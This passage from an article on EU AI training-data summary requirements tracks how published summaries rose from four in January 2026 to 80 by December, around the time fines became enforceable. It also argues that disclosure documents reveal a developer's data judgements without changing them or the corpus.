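The laws have changed what companies publish. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for European summaries and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although the duty had applied to new models for five months. By 7 August, days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39. By early December it had found 80, including some from all six of those companies and from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. It listed another 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that seemed to need a summary but had none. Some of the increase reflects new models and longer searching, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered more than the duty alone.

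Summaries don't necessarily improve as more are published. The Apertus team met Blankvoort and colleagues, accepted their criticisms of its first summary and promised to take them into account. The transparency grade then fell from A for the first version to B+ for Apertus 1.5, whose summary lacks the details about crawlers.

None of this shows that a developer has changed its data because of a disclosure law. The summaries would be unlikely to reveal such a change, because a developer could replace its quality filter or double the weight of one source and still file the same summary. A company might also respond by switching to licensed data, about which it has to disclose less.

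Documentation lets other people see a developer's judgements and challenge them. It doesn't make those judgements neutral or change the corpus. Documenting C4's blocklist didn't make the corpus more balanced, but it allowed researchers to publish a version filtered without it for other developers to use.
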